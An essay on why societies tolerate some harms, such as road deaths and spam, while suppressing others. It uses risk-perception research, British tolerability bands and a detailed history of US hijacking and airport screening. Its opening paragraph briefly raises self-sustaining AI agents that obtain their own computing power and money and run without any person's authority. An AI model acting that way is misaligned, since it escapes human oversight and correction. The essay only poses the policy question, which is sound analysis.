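# Why Societies Live With Some Harms and Suppress Others

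## What it means for a society to tolerate a harm

Every society lives with some harms and works to end others. Road deaths, fraud and spam email continue year after year, and governments, firms and individuals try to limit them. Societies try to suppress aircraft hijacking, however, and passengers still queue for security checks decades after hijackings became rare. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and public health researchers have tried to explain the difference, and safety regulators have had to include some answer in their rules. The same question arises for self-sustaining AI agents, which are AI systems that obtain their own computing power and money and keep running without any person's authority. Societies might limit such agents, as they do spam, or try to eliminate them and prevent their return.

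The number of people a harm kills each year is a poor guide to whether a society tolerates or suppresses it. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (Mueller and Stewart, 2018) compares American death tolls from several causes. Drug overdoses killed 52,404 people in 2015, and bathtub drownings killed 431 in 2011. Terrorism killed 117 people from 2002 to 2016, about eight a year. That period excludes the attacks of September 11, 2001, but even the average for 1970 to 2016, which includes them, is 74 deaths a year, compared with roughly 200 from accidents caused by deer. Yet Mueller and Stewart estimate that American counterterrorism spending would have had to save 11,797 lives a year to justify its cost.

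### Signs of toleration and suppression

A tolerated harm is one that people expect to continue and that institutions manage without trying to end. Many tolerated harms are endemic, which is the epidemiologists' word for a disease that persists at a roughly steady level in a population. Sustained suppression is a costly effort to drive a harm close to zero, continued after the harm has become rare. An observer has to tell toleration from suppression by how people behave, because people can detest a harm they tolerate and spend a great deal of money managing it.

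One way to test whether a society tolerates a harm is to look at how it responds to the next case. If it tolerates the harm, the case is counted, and police, hospitals or insurers handle it under existing rules. If it suppresses the harm, a single case can lead to an inquiry, a new law or a closed airport. Punishing the culprit is separate from changing policy. American police put great effort into murder cases, but the country had 15,809 homicides in 2014, and one more rarely changes any law. By this test, the United States is closer to tolerating homicide than the length of its prison sentences suggests.

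Spending per incident prevented is a more direct measure, but it is much harder to estimate because nobody observes the incidents that did not happen. Former Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2009 that the security measures adopted after September 11 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. Mueller and Stewart reviewed 124 Islamist plots against the United States up to 2017, 97 of which the authorities had stopped, and judged that without those arrests the yearly toll might have risen from six deaths to 12 or perhaps 18. With the same budget, the cost per life saved differs between these two accounts by a factor of a thousand or more.

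The most reliable sign that a society is suppressing a harm is that its efforts last. A panic can also produce inquiries and large budgets, but it lapses when attention moves on. Suppression continues after the harm has peaked, and people keep funding it even when recent cases are few and the need is hardest to demonstrate.

### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health has the most developed vocabulary for degrees of success against a harm. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998), Dowdle set out definitions from an expert workshop held the year before. Control means that deliberate effort has reduced a disease to "a locally acceptable level" and must continue to keep it there, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means no new cases in a defined area, and it also requires continued measures. Dowdle distinguished eliminating a disease, such as neonatal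 tetanus, from eliminating the infection itself, such as measles or polio. Eradication means no new cases worldwide, permanently, after which the measures can stop. Extinction means the agent no longer exists even in laboratories, and Dowdle had no example of it.

*Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (2023) reports that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, in 1977. Eradication programmes against malaria, hookworm and yellow fever failed.

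Dowdle held that the definitions of control and elimination also fit noninfectious diseases, and they fit other harms fairly well. A tolerated harm is under control, at a level that somebody has found acceptable and that may differ between countries. Sustained suppression resembles elimination, with almost no cases in one territory and permanent monitoring. Eradication has no obvious counterpart among harms that people inflict on purpose. Smallpox had no host other than humans, so it stopped spreading once the last chain of human infection was broken, whereas anyone can get the idea of hijacking an aircraft from an old newspaper. Eradication is attractive largely because the costs eventually stop, and a government that suppresses a deliberate harm cannot count on that.

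Feasibility also matters, though arguments about fear and politics can obscure it. Dowdle gave three main conditions for eradicating a disease: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test that finds infections capable of spreading, and an agent that needs humans for its life cycle, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment. In 1993 an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable. So a society may live with a harm simply because nobody has the tools to do better. Even when the tools exist, the money could be spent on other health needs, and Dowdle warned that a failed campaign damages credibility as well as wasting money.

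The line between control and elimination can also move for political reasons. Officials have set targets of "elimination as a public health issue", which for leprosy means fewer than one case per 10,000 people (*Towards the endgame and beyond*). A country of 100 million people could meet that target with almost 10,000 patients. In *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues (1998) suggested dropping the word "elimination" and stating the degree of control instead, because they found it too hard to distinguish from "eradication", its synonym in many languages.

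### The British bands of tolerable risk

Regulators need to decide in advance which dangers they will permit. In a report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield asked Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to state what levels of risk were tolerable, and HSE then began to publish its reasoning. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (HSE, 1988) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, though people often use the words interchangeably. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and want it reduced further where possible, whereas those who accept it are content to take it more or less as it stands.

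HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks from every kind of work into three bands. HSE would rule out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it. It permits a tolerable risk only if those who create it have made it as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the burden of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A broadly acceptable risk is one that people would regard as trivial in daily life. HSE set the upper limit of the tolerable band at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both.

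HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even workers in agriculture and forestry, one of the most dangerous sectors, had a risk of about 1 in 13,000 in 1999–2000. More often the decision depends on what HSE calls societal concern, which tends to arise when a hazard could kill many people at once, when people find the danger hard to judge, when it threatens children or other vulnerable groups, or when some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. Such concern can prompt action even when the average risk is low. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is within the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still responded with enforcement and publicity because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks.

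HSE also treats a single disaster as far worse than the same number of deaths one at a time. For a major industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. A site with exactly that risk of killing exactly 50 people would cause, on average, one death a century. HSE took the limit from a political judgment about one place, the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had found that risk just tolerable after debates in Parliament.

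HSE calls a risk "tolerable" only if it has been reduced as far as is practicable. Whether a society tolerates a harm depends instead on how people behave, and they may live for decades with a harm that nobody has bothered to reduce that far.

The bands are still used and disputed. In March 2026 the British government told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret them. The deadline was June 2026, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an outside assessment that some key clarifications, including ones on the definition of risk, were over 90 days late.

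### Rival explanations

Much of the research on unequal responses to risk begins with how people judge danger. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, on the assumption that long-settled habits show what a society will tolerate. Vaclav Smil recounts the main result in an extract from *How the World Really Works* on Literary Hub. People will take risks perhaps a thousand times as great as the imposed risks they dread when they choose an activity and feel in control of it, as in climbing or skydiving.

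Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that people's habits show which risks they accept, and in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they asked people directly. The participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and handguns to nuclear power. They judged the overall risk or benefit of each and rated its risk on nine seven-point scales: whether people take it voluntarily, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how much control people have over it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Participants thought many of the current risks were too high, which counted against Starr's assumption that a society must find a risk acceptable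 if it has lived with it for long.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a larger study in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities. Many of the ratings were correlated; for example, people tended to call the same hazards uncontrollable and catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying ones, reduced most of the ratings to two dimensions. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combines invisibility, newness, delayed harm and poor scientific understanding. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' ratings of risk followed the annual death toll much more closely. Slovic also pointed out that even a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can alarm people, because they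 take it as a signal that worse may follow.

Intent seems to matter too. Schneier (2006), in *Perceived Risk vs. Actual Risk*, reports the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that people overreact to deliberate acts and offences against their morals, and underreact to accidents and slow change. In Gilbert's example, people worry more about anthrax than influenza, although in a typical year anthrax kills almost nobody and influenza kills between 250,000 and 500,000 people.

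All of this is evidence about opinion, which is not enough to explain policy. Ratings also cannot show which quality of a hazard drives the demand for action when several occur together. Separating them requires experiments that vary one factor at a time. Dread may also be partly a result of the response to a hazard. HSE drew on the theory of the social amplification of risk, which holds that press coverage, disputes among experts and the reactions of institutions increase or reduce public alarm after an event.

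Even an alarmed public needs somebody to organise it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why victims often fail to organise. Suppose that a fraud costs a million people £10 each and that a £100,000 campaign would end it. The campaign would save the victims a hundred times what it cost, but no single victim would gain by paying for it, and each would benefit from its success without contributing. If ten companies shared the same £10 million loss equally, any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes tend to organise better than large groups with small ones, unless the large group can offer its members some private reward for joining. The same argument applies to industries that profit from an activity and would have to pay to make it safer. It applies better to financial losses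 than to deaths, since a death is never a small loss to the victim's family.

Economists have a less gloomy account, in which some toleration is simply good sense. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), wrote the loss that crime causes to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

where O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the probability that an offender is convicted, and f the severity of the punishment. The last term is the social cost of punishing people. Its coefficient b is close to zero for fines, which only move money from one pocket to another, and greater than one for prison, which society has to pay for. A higher p or f deters offences and so reduces D, but police, courts and prisons cost money. The loss is smallest at the point where stopping one more offence would cost as much as the offence itself, and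 at that point some crime will usually remain. This is the sense in which economists speak of an optimal amount of crime.

Becker's reasoning readily explains why a society would live with spam or shoplifting. It less easily explains heavy spending on harms that have become rare, unless one counts public fear as part of the harm or believes that the next incident could be far worse than the last. Mueller and Stewart reject both defences in the case of terrorism. They note that in 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not, and none occurred. That is fair evidence against Allison's estimate, but it does not show that the true probability was negligible, because when a catastrophe has never occurred, the past record gives little basis for telling a small probability from a tiny one.

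Some philosophers think cost-benefit calculations leave out something people are right to care about. Jonathan Wolff's "Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety" (2006) argued that the usual methods of assessing risk take too little account of what causes a hazard. Two hazards may threaten the same number of lives, but if one comes from malice or negligence, people will blame somebody for it, and those responsible may feel ashamed of letting it happen. Wolff wanted to add cause to the calculation as a separate variable. On this view, a calculation that omits cause cannot by itself prove a policy irrational, though a fuller one still might.

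### Whether equal tolls call for equal treatment

The charge of irrationality is that if two hazards kill the same number of people, a government that spends far more on one could save more lives by moving money to the other. In *Why It Is Not Unreasonable to Fear Terrorism* (2023), Fish replied that the comparison misuses the figures and leaves out morally relevant differences.

Fish compares two cases. In Toxin, a household chemical carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death until a chemical reaction cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000. In Gunman, a man is about to fire one bullet into a crowd of 1,000 people when another 9,000 join it. Each person's risk falls tenfold in both cases. The toxin has become less dangerous, since it will now kill a tenth as many of any group exposed to it, but the gunman is exactly as dangerous as before. Fish thinks terrorism is more like the gunman. On this view, dividing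 the number of victims by a continent's population makes terrorism look small but gives a government no information about what the attackers can do.

The moral differences concern consent and the role of the state. Driving benefits nearly everyone, including the people it endangers, so they have some reason to agree to the risk from careful drivers. Terrorists use their victims as instruments, and nobody has reason to consent to that, however small the risk. Fish adds that protection from violence is among the state's oldest duties, which the European Court of Human Rights and the South African constitution recognise, while preventing bathtub drownings is largely the responsibility of bathtub owners.

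These arguments show that equal death tolls do not by themselves require equal treatment. They leave open how unequal the treatment should be, and Fish does not claim to defend any particular policy. On that question, much of the cost-benefit critics' argument still holds. If Mueller and Stewart are right that the arrests prevented about six to twelve deaths a year, the moral difference alone could justify the spending only if one death from terrorism counted as much as roughly one to two thousand ordinary deaths. Few people would put it that high, though the calculation leaves out economic damage, fear and any chance of a much larger attack.

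Homicide is also a problem for Fish's argument. It is deliberate violence covered by the state's duty, and it kills far more Americans than terrorism does, yet it has not provoked a comparable effort to end it. Fish's explanation is that a murderer usually has some reason to kill a particular person, so most people can tell themselves that the reason does not apply to them, whereas a terrorist's victims could have been anyone. That may well explain the difference in fear, but it is hard to see why it would weaken the state's duty to a murder victim.

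### Seven factors

The rival explanations point to features to look for in a particular harm. Seven of these features are definite enough to compare across cases.

- Diffuse losses fall on so many victims that few have reason to organise against them. Olson's theory predicts that such harms will persist even when the total is large.
- Visible deaths are deaths that people can trace to the harm one by one, as opposed to deaths that appear only in statistics.
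- Private mitigation is protection that individuals and firms buy or build for themselves, such as filters, insurance and refunds. It may reduce the damage and, with it, the pressure on governments to act.
- A culpable actor is an identifiable person or organisation that the public can blame and the state can reach. Blame without reach may produce anger and little else.
- A choke point is a place that the harm must pass through and where a few controls can stop most of it.
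- The host activity is the valued activity in which the harm occurs, such as driving, email or air travel. Its value, and the strength of the groups organised to defend it, may limit how much inconvenience a remedy can impose.
- The worst case is the largest harm that people believe the next incident could cause. A mistaken belief can move policy as much as a correct one.

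## Aircraft hijacking

The United States tolerated aircraft hijacking for more than a decade, even though it seems a clear example of a harm that societies suppress. On May 1, 1961, a passenger forced an American airliner to fly to Cuba in the first recorded hijacking of a US-registered aircraft. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes (1978) counted seven more by the end of 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and one in 1973. His counts include failed attempts.

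The remedy that eventually worked, screening every passenger, was known early on. In July 1968 Irving Ripp of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told a Senate hearing that the problem was impossible to solve "short of searching every passenger". Senator George Smathers pointed out that some prisons and military sites already used metal detectors. Ripp answered that detectors would frighten passengers and bring complaints about privacy, and no senator pursued the idea. Airlines did not have to screen everyone for another four and a half years.

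### Compliance as a policy

The airlines caused much of the delay. According to the journalist Brendan Koerner in *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), they had spent heavily on lobbyists and could block any security measure that might inconvenience their customers. They worried that people treated as suspects would drive instead of flying.

The airlines chose to give hijackers what they wanted. In a November 1968 memo, Eastern Air Lines told crews to comply with any armed demand and forbade attempts to disarm the gunman. According to Koerner, every cockpit carried charts of the Caribbean, whatever the flight's destination, and pilots had cards with useful Spanish phrases. Air traffic controllers in Miami had a dedicated phone line to their Cuban counterparts, and the Swiss embassy in Havana kept a form letter for requesting the return of stolen planes. Koerner called this "risk management" in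 an interview with NPR (2016).

The airlines' policy of complying with hijackers worked quite well for a while. TIME's *What Can Be Done About Skyjacking* (1969) counted 46 hijackings to Cuba since 1961 without an injury, and the airlines had noticed no fall in traffic to Florida. Each hijacking cost an airline about $8,500, or $20,000 to $30,000 according to the podcast 99% Invisible. Even at $30,000 each, the 40 attempts in 1969, the worst year, would have cost the industry $1.2 million. Screening every passenger cost airlines and airports $71.56 million in 1974. Compliance was much cheaper for an airline, as long as hijackers only wanted to be flown to Havana.

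### The profile, the marshals and the first deaths

In February 1969 the FAA convened a task force, which had to find a measure that most travellers would never notice. Its psychologist, John Dailey, studied more than 70 past cases and concluded that hijackers could be recognised at check-in by behaviour such as avoiding eye contact or showing little concern for their luggage. He wrote a checklist for ticket agents, who would discreetly send anyone matching it to be checked with a metal detector. In a trial at nine airports, agents picked out 1,268 of 226,000 passengers, and the police arrested 24 of them on weapons or drugs charges.

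Airlines began adopting the system voluntarily in late 1969. There was one hijacking in American airspace in January 1970 and one in February, and cleaners started finding guns and knives in the potted plants outside terminals. But the system depended on busy ticket agents staying alert. Crews also did not know which passengers had been searched, so they could not tell whether a hijacker who claimed to have a bomb was bluffing.

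Both weaknesses mattered more once hijackers wanted something other than transport. On June 4, 1970, Arthur Barkley, who had a grievance over a tax bill, boarded a TWA flight in Phoenix with a pistol, a razor and a can of petrol. The gate's only metal detector was broken and the two agents were barely looking at passengers. Barkley demanded $100 million. TWA had no procedure for ransom because everyone in the industry had assumed hijackers only wanted to go somewhere. It brought him $100,750, which enraged him. Fighter jets followed the plane in case he tried to crash it into a populated area. He shot the co-pilot before FBI agents captured him.

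In September 1970 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized several airliners, some of them American, and blew them up on the ground. President Nixon responded with a plan to put armed marshals on flights. The government wanted 4,000 marshals at an initial cost of $80 million a year, more than airlines and airports would spend on universal screening in 1974. It proposed to pay for them by raising the tax on domestic tickets by half a percent and on international tickets by two dollars.

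The airlines' trade association objected that most passengers would be paying for marshals who were not on their flight. Airlines also threatened to cut services. The American Automobile Association supported the tax, hoping that more expensive tickets would persuade people to drive. By early December the proposal had failed, and the government cut its target to 1,200 marshals. Airlines told their agents to bump marshals from full flights to make room for paying customers. Even the original force would have been spread thinly across about 14,000 airline departures a day.

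By then hijackers had begun to kill people. A co-pilot died in March 1970, and on June 11, 1971 Gregory White shot and killed Howard Franks, the first passenger killed in an American hijacking. White had walked across the tarmac at Chicago's O'Hare airport and up the aircraft steps without a boarding pass. Because he had no ticket, no agent had checked him against the profile. The press and public criticised TWA, but its spokesman asked "How far can the airlines go?" and the airline refused to change its boarding procedures.

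Passengers could insure themselves against hijacking. For $75 a flight, Lloyd's of London offered $500 for each day of captivity, up to $2,500 for medical costs and $5,000 for death or dismemberment. These policies suggest that insurers, and presumably some travellers, expected hijackings to continue.

### Flight 49 and compulsory screening

The government imposed screening only after hijacking had peaked. Benjamin O. Davis Jr., the retired general in charge of the federal programme, reported in *The Government's Response to Hijacking* (1973) that hijackers succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts in 1969 but in only 10 of 31 in 1972. The number of incidents alone therefore cannot explain the timing.

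The incidents had become more dangerous, however. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom and disappeared. Landes counted 17 imitators, all of whom failed. In March 1972 a bomb exploded on one jetliner and searchers found a device on another. According to Aviation Week's *This Week in Aviation History*, Davis said that month, "We are in a fight for the survival" of the industry. In July Nixon ordered the screening of everyone boarding certain shuttle flights. The Senate passed a bill that would in substance have required universal screening, but it died in negotiations with the House. By September the Department of Transportation's own recommendations were under review.

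In late October 1972, four men wanted for murder and bank robbery shot their way onto an Eastern plane in Houston, killing an airline employee. On November 10, three armed fugitives took over Southern Airways Flight 49 after it left Birmingham, Alabama. They demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the plane into the nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The airline delivered about $2 million. During a stop in Florida, the FBI shot out some of the plane's tyres, and the hijackers shot the co-pilot and made the captain take off anyway. The journey lasted more than a day and ended in Havana, where Cuban police arrested the hijackers. On December 5, the US government announced an emergency order requiring airlines to screen all passengers from January 5, 1973.

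Most later accounts treat the threat to Oak Ridge as the turning point. CFR Education, for example, attributes the order to officials' realising how many people such a hijacking could kill. Davis, however, attributed the order to the violence of the two autumn hijackings and never mentioned Oak Ridge. The idea of a deliberate crash was not new either. The military had prepared for one during Barkley's hijacking, and another group had threatened a nuclear plant in 1971, as The Conversation's *D.B. Cooper, the changing nature of hijackings* points out. Davis may have left out Oak Ridge to avoid publicising the idea, so the omission does not show that the threat had no influence. Most likely, the threat helped to end resistance to a plan that officials had already drawn up.

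The order required everyone boarding to clear a metal detector or, where there was none, agree to a search. Airlines also had to inspect all hand luggage. A companion rule required airports to post armed local police at the checkpoints. Airport operators sued, and the courts delayed that rule by ten days, until February 16.

Who should pay for security remained contentious. Davis opposed a federal security force as wasteful, noting that some 200 airports boarded only about 50 passengers a day. He wanted passengers to pay through their fares, and in March 1973 Western Airlines obtained permission to add a security charge to its tickets. Koerner said in an interview published by KPBS (2013) that passenger numbers rose about 15 percent in the first year of screening. Other things may have caused the rise, but it counts against the airlines' old fear that screening would drive customers away.

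### The agreement with Cuba

For most of this period the government could often identify a hijacker but not arrest him, because he was in Cuba. The United States was partly responsible. In August 1961 Cuba proposed that each country immediately return anyone who hijacked the other's planes or ships. The Kennedy administration declined (Porat, 2024, *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States*), probably because it would have had to send back Cubans who had seized planes to reach Florida and whom it regarded as refugees.

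By 1969 the American government wanted an agreement, but it still expected to grant asylum to most hijackers coming from Cuba. The Cubans insisted on strict reciprocity and did not reply to an American draft. They had passed a law that September allowing the return of hijackers to countries that did the same for Cuba.

Flight 49 alarmed both governments. Cuba did not want to be associated with an air disaster or to shelter violent criminals who came only to avoid extradition, and it was trying to repair relations with its Latin American neighbours. On February 15, 1973, the two countries signed a five-year agreement. Each had to return hijackers or try them under its own laws for the offence with the most severe penalty. Either country could show leniency only to people who were wanted for strictly political reasons, faced imminent death and had no other way to escape, and only if they had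 injured nobody and extorted no money. By signing, the United States accepted a limit on asylum that it had rejected 11 years earlier.

### Why the hijackings stopped

New security checks and a new agreement came within six weeks of each other, so it is hard to say what ended the wave. Landes applied Becker's theory that offenders weigh likely gains against likely punishment. He used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with several others, to relate the number of hijackings in each quarter from 1961 to 1976 to three deterrents: the chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker would be imprisoned, and the length of the sentence. About half the quarters had no hijackings, and therefore no direct evidence on the chance of capture, so he estimated it for those quarters. As a check, he put 143 incidents in order and counted the days and flights between each one and the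 next.

Stronger deterrence was associated with fewer hijackings under both methods. The authorities caught only 15 percent of the 1968 hijackers within a year, but they caught all the hijackers from 1973 to 1976.

Landes tested the view that hijacking was a fad that would have died out anyway, using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad's strength. When he added them to his equations, a higher chance of capture was still associated with fewer American hijackings. He estimated that halving the foreign total for 1968 to 1972, from 174 to 87, would have meant 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings, while raising the average chance of capture from 0.45 to 0.8 would have meant 68 to 78 fewer. He also checked whether American deterrence appeared to explain foreign hijackings, as it should have if its apparent effect at home were a coincidence of timing, and found that it did not. The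 test is imperfect, since foreign hijackings may have fallen partly because other countries were tightening security too, but a fad alone does not explain the figures well.

To estimate the effect of screening, Landes refitted his equations using only data up to the end of 1972 and projected them forward. He assumed no compulsory screening and a chance of capture fixed at 0.81, his figure for 1972. The equations predicted 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place between the start of 1973 and September 1976. In his conclusion, the upper figure appears as 67, and later researchers have repeated that number, but his cost calculations are consistent only with 60. Elsewhere he gives the share of offenders caught in 1972 as 0.60, and assuming a lower chance of capture would have produced a larger estimate.

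Landes attributed about 55 percent of the reduction to the prospect of being stopped at the gate, and the rest to the greater chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. The agreement with Cuba could have contributed only to the second part, and probably contributed little, because the share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba had already fallen from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972, as reports spread that Cuba treated them badly.

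Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) later studied hijackings worldwide in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. They assembled records of 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and analysed 826 of them, up to 1985, in detail. They used a Cox model to estimate how different conditions changed the rate at which the next hijacking attempt occurred.

| Measure | Effect on the rate of new attempts |
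|---|---|
| Cuba makes hijacking a crime (dated October 1970 in the study) | About a third lower for flights diverted to Cuba |
| FAA orders tighter screening, by a method of the airline's choice (January 1972) | No reduction for flights from US airports |
| Metal detectors, police at checkpoints and the US–Cuba agreement (January–February 1973) | About 80 percent lower for flights from US airports, and about half as high elsewhere |

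The percentages are calculated from the coefficients that Dugan and colleagues report. The three measures of early 1973 came too close together for the researchers to separate their effects. But Dugan and colleagues suggest that the 1972 order may have failed because potential hijackers didn't notice it. That order let airlines choose among the profile, a metal detector, an identity check and a physical search, whereas a metal detector at every gate was hard to miss.

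Failure also seems to have discouraged imitation. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after a run of successful hijackings, but not after a run of attempts in general. They summarise an earlier study by Robert Holden, which estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts on average. After the 1973 measures, the estimated chance that a hijacking from an American airport would succeed fell from 0.30 to 0.05. If only successful hijackings attract imitators, checkpoints that make attempts fail may also prevent later attempts.

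The 1973 measures had an estimated effect of reducing hijackings by terrorists, but the effect was not statistically significant. This is limited evidence that the measures failed, because there were only 123 such hijackings and the difference between the effects on terrorist and other hijackings could easily have been due to chance.

Hijacking attempts rose again after subsiding in 1973. Dugan and colleagues recorded 20 attempts on flights from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, about half the number in the worst year. Screening stayed in place through this revival and the long lull that followed, with no recorded attempts from 1992 until 2000.

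### The price of a prevented hijacking

Landes estimated that screening added $194.24 million to security costs from 1973 to September 1976, in 1974 dollars, after deducting what the government saved on marshals and other security staff. If screening prevented 41 to 60 hijackings, preventing each one cost $3.24 million to $4.74 million. Attributing the entire increase in the chance of capture to the Cuban agreement overstates the agreement's effect, but under that assumption screening prevented fewer hijackings, at a cost of $4.74 million to $9.25 million each.

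He then asked how bad being hijacked would have to be for screening to pay. The extra cost was 26.46 cents per passenger, and screening reduced the probability that a flight would be hijacked by between 0.000001207 and 0.000003449. For a passenger who cares only about average gains and losses, the two sides balance when the fall in probability multiplied by the loss from a hijacking equals 26.46 cents:

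$0.2646 ÷ 0.000003449 = $76,718

$0.2646 ÷ 0.000001207 = $219,221

Screening was therefore worth its cost only if the average hijacked passenger suffered a loss equivalent to at least $76,718, and perhaps as much as $219,221. Those were large sums in 1974, and they leave out the time passengers spent in queues. Valuing that time at ten cents per passenger would raise the range to roughly $106,000 to $302,000.

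A night in Havana was hardly as bad as the break-even loss, but that loss is an average, so a small chance of a fatal crash could account for most of it. Landes called the costs enormous but did not try to value the benefits. His calculation also leaves out harm to people on the ground, even though a crash at Oak Ridge would have threatened them.

### Security after September 2001

By 2001 airport security had become lax in places. *Aviation Security*, from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, cites a 1999 inspector general's report which found that government investigators had repeatedly got into secure areas of airports. Airlines and their contractors still did the screening. On September 11 hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The old advice to comply assumed that hijackers wanted to land somewhere, but these hijackers did not. In November Congress made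 the federal government responsible for screening and created what is now the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

The TSA has requested $11.7 billion for the 2027 fiscal year (Airport Industry-News, *TSA sets out 11.7bn budget request for 2027 to facilitate technology upgrades*). Its acting head told Congress that it screened 906.7 million passengers in 2025 (McNeill, 2026). Dividing the request by that number gives about $12.90 per passenger, compared with Landes's 26.46 cents, or roughly $1.75 at today's prices. The comparison is loose because the TSA does much more than the checkpoints of 1973 did.

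Mueller and Stewart argue that counterterrorism spending would have to save an implausible number of lives to justify itself, and their criticism has some force for the TSA. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the TSA would have to save 1,170 lives a year to justify its budget, equivalent to preventing an attack on the scale of September 11 about every two and a half years. The usual reply is that attacks are rare because security deters them. Landes's projection supports that reply for the 1970s, when there were 11 hijackings instead of a predicted 52 to 71. Attacks also cause economic damage, so the TSA could justify its budget by saving fewer lives.

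The reply supports having checkpoints more strongly than it supports spending $11.7 billion on them. Landes compared universal screening with the patchy system before it, so nobody can infer from his results what the last billion dollars buys today. The critics have the better case on that narrower question, at least until someone estimates how many attacks the additional spending prevents.

The American government is now trying to reduce its own role in screening passengers. In April 2026 it proposed cutting more than 9,400 TSA jobs and about $1.5 billion, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Trump administration proposes cutting 9,400 TSA workers, $1.5 billion from budget* (2026). It also wants to make small airports use private screeners, according to the *Hearing Report* from AAAE, the association of airport executives. Wimbish (2026), in *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous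 Past*, presents privatisation as a return to the arrangements before September 11. Passengers would still be searched under both proposals, and the argument is over who should search them and at what cost. Even the airlines have changed their position on paying for security. In 1970 they helped to defeat a ticket tax for marshals. In *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), their trade association, A4A, complained that the government would divert $1.68 billion of passengers' security fees to paying down debt in 2027, and asked Congress to spend the money on aviation security.

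## Road deaths

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Crashes are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29. The death rate fell by 21 percent between 2011 and 2025, although the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles. The number of deaths fell by only 9 percent, according to Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*. Deaths fell by 36 percent in WHO's European region and rose by 17 percent in its African region.

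WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said of road deaths that "none are acceptable". The same day, governments adopted a United Nations declaration to help meet their target of halving deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030. They had missed an earlier target of halving them by 2020.

American road deaths reached a recent peak of more than 43,000 in 2021 (AgriNews, 2026), then fell to 41,025 in 2023 and 39,254 in 2024 (Overdrive, *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, 2026). The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated 36,640 deaths for 2025, or about 100 a day (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). It estimated 16,750 for the first half of 2026, 2.5 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

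In a country of about 342 million people, the 2025 toll amounts to a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 9,300. That is slightly above 1 in 10,000, the level at which Britain's HSE would normally rule out a workplace danger to the public. HSE's limit applies to risks that employers impose on others. People accept larger risks when they choose them, as drivers do, but pedestrians have little control over the cars. More than half of the people killed on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle.

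### The fight over American streets

Americans did not accept road deaths at first. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes the city street before the car as a place where people walked wherever they liked and children played. Early motorists in cities killed mostly pedestrians, many of them children, and the press usually blamed the driver. A 1923 newspaper cartoon showed the car as Moloch, the god to whom parents sacrificed their children.

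Cities also mourned the dead in public. In 1922 about 10,000 children marched through New York in a safety parade, and 1,054 of them represented the children who had died in accidents the year before. Baltimore and St. Louis put up monuments to dead children. Norton compares these ceremonies to the ones towns were holding for soldiers killed in the First World War.

In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. Governors would have enforced the limit without police having to catch speeders. Local car dealers wrote to every car owner in the city and bought newspaper advertisements against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

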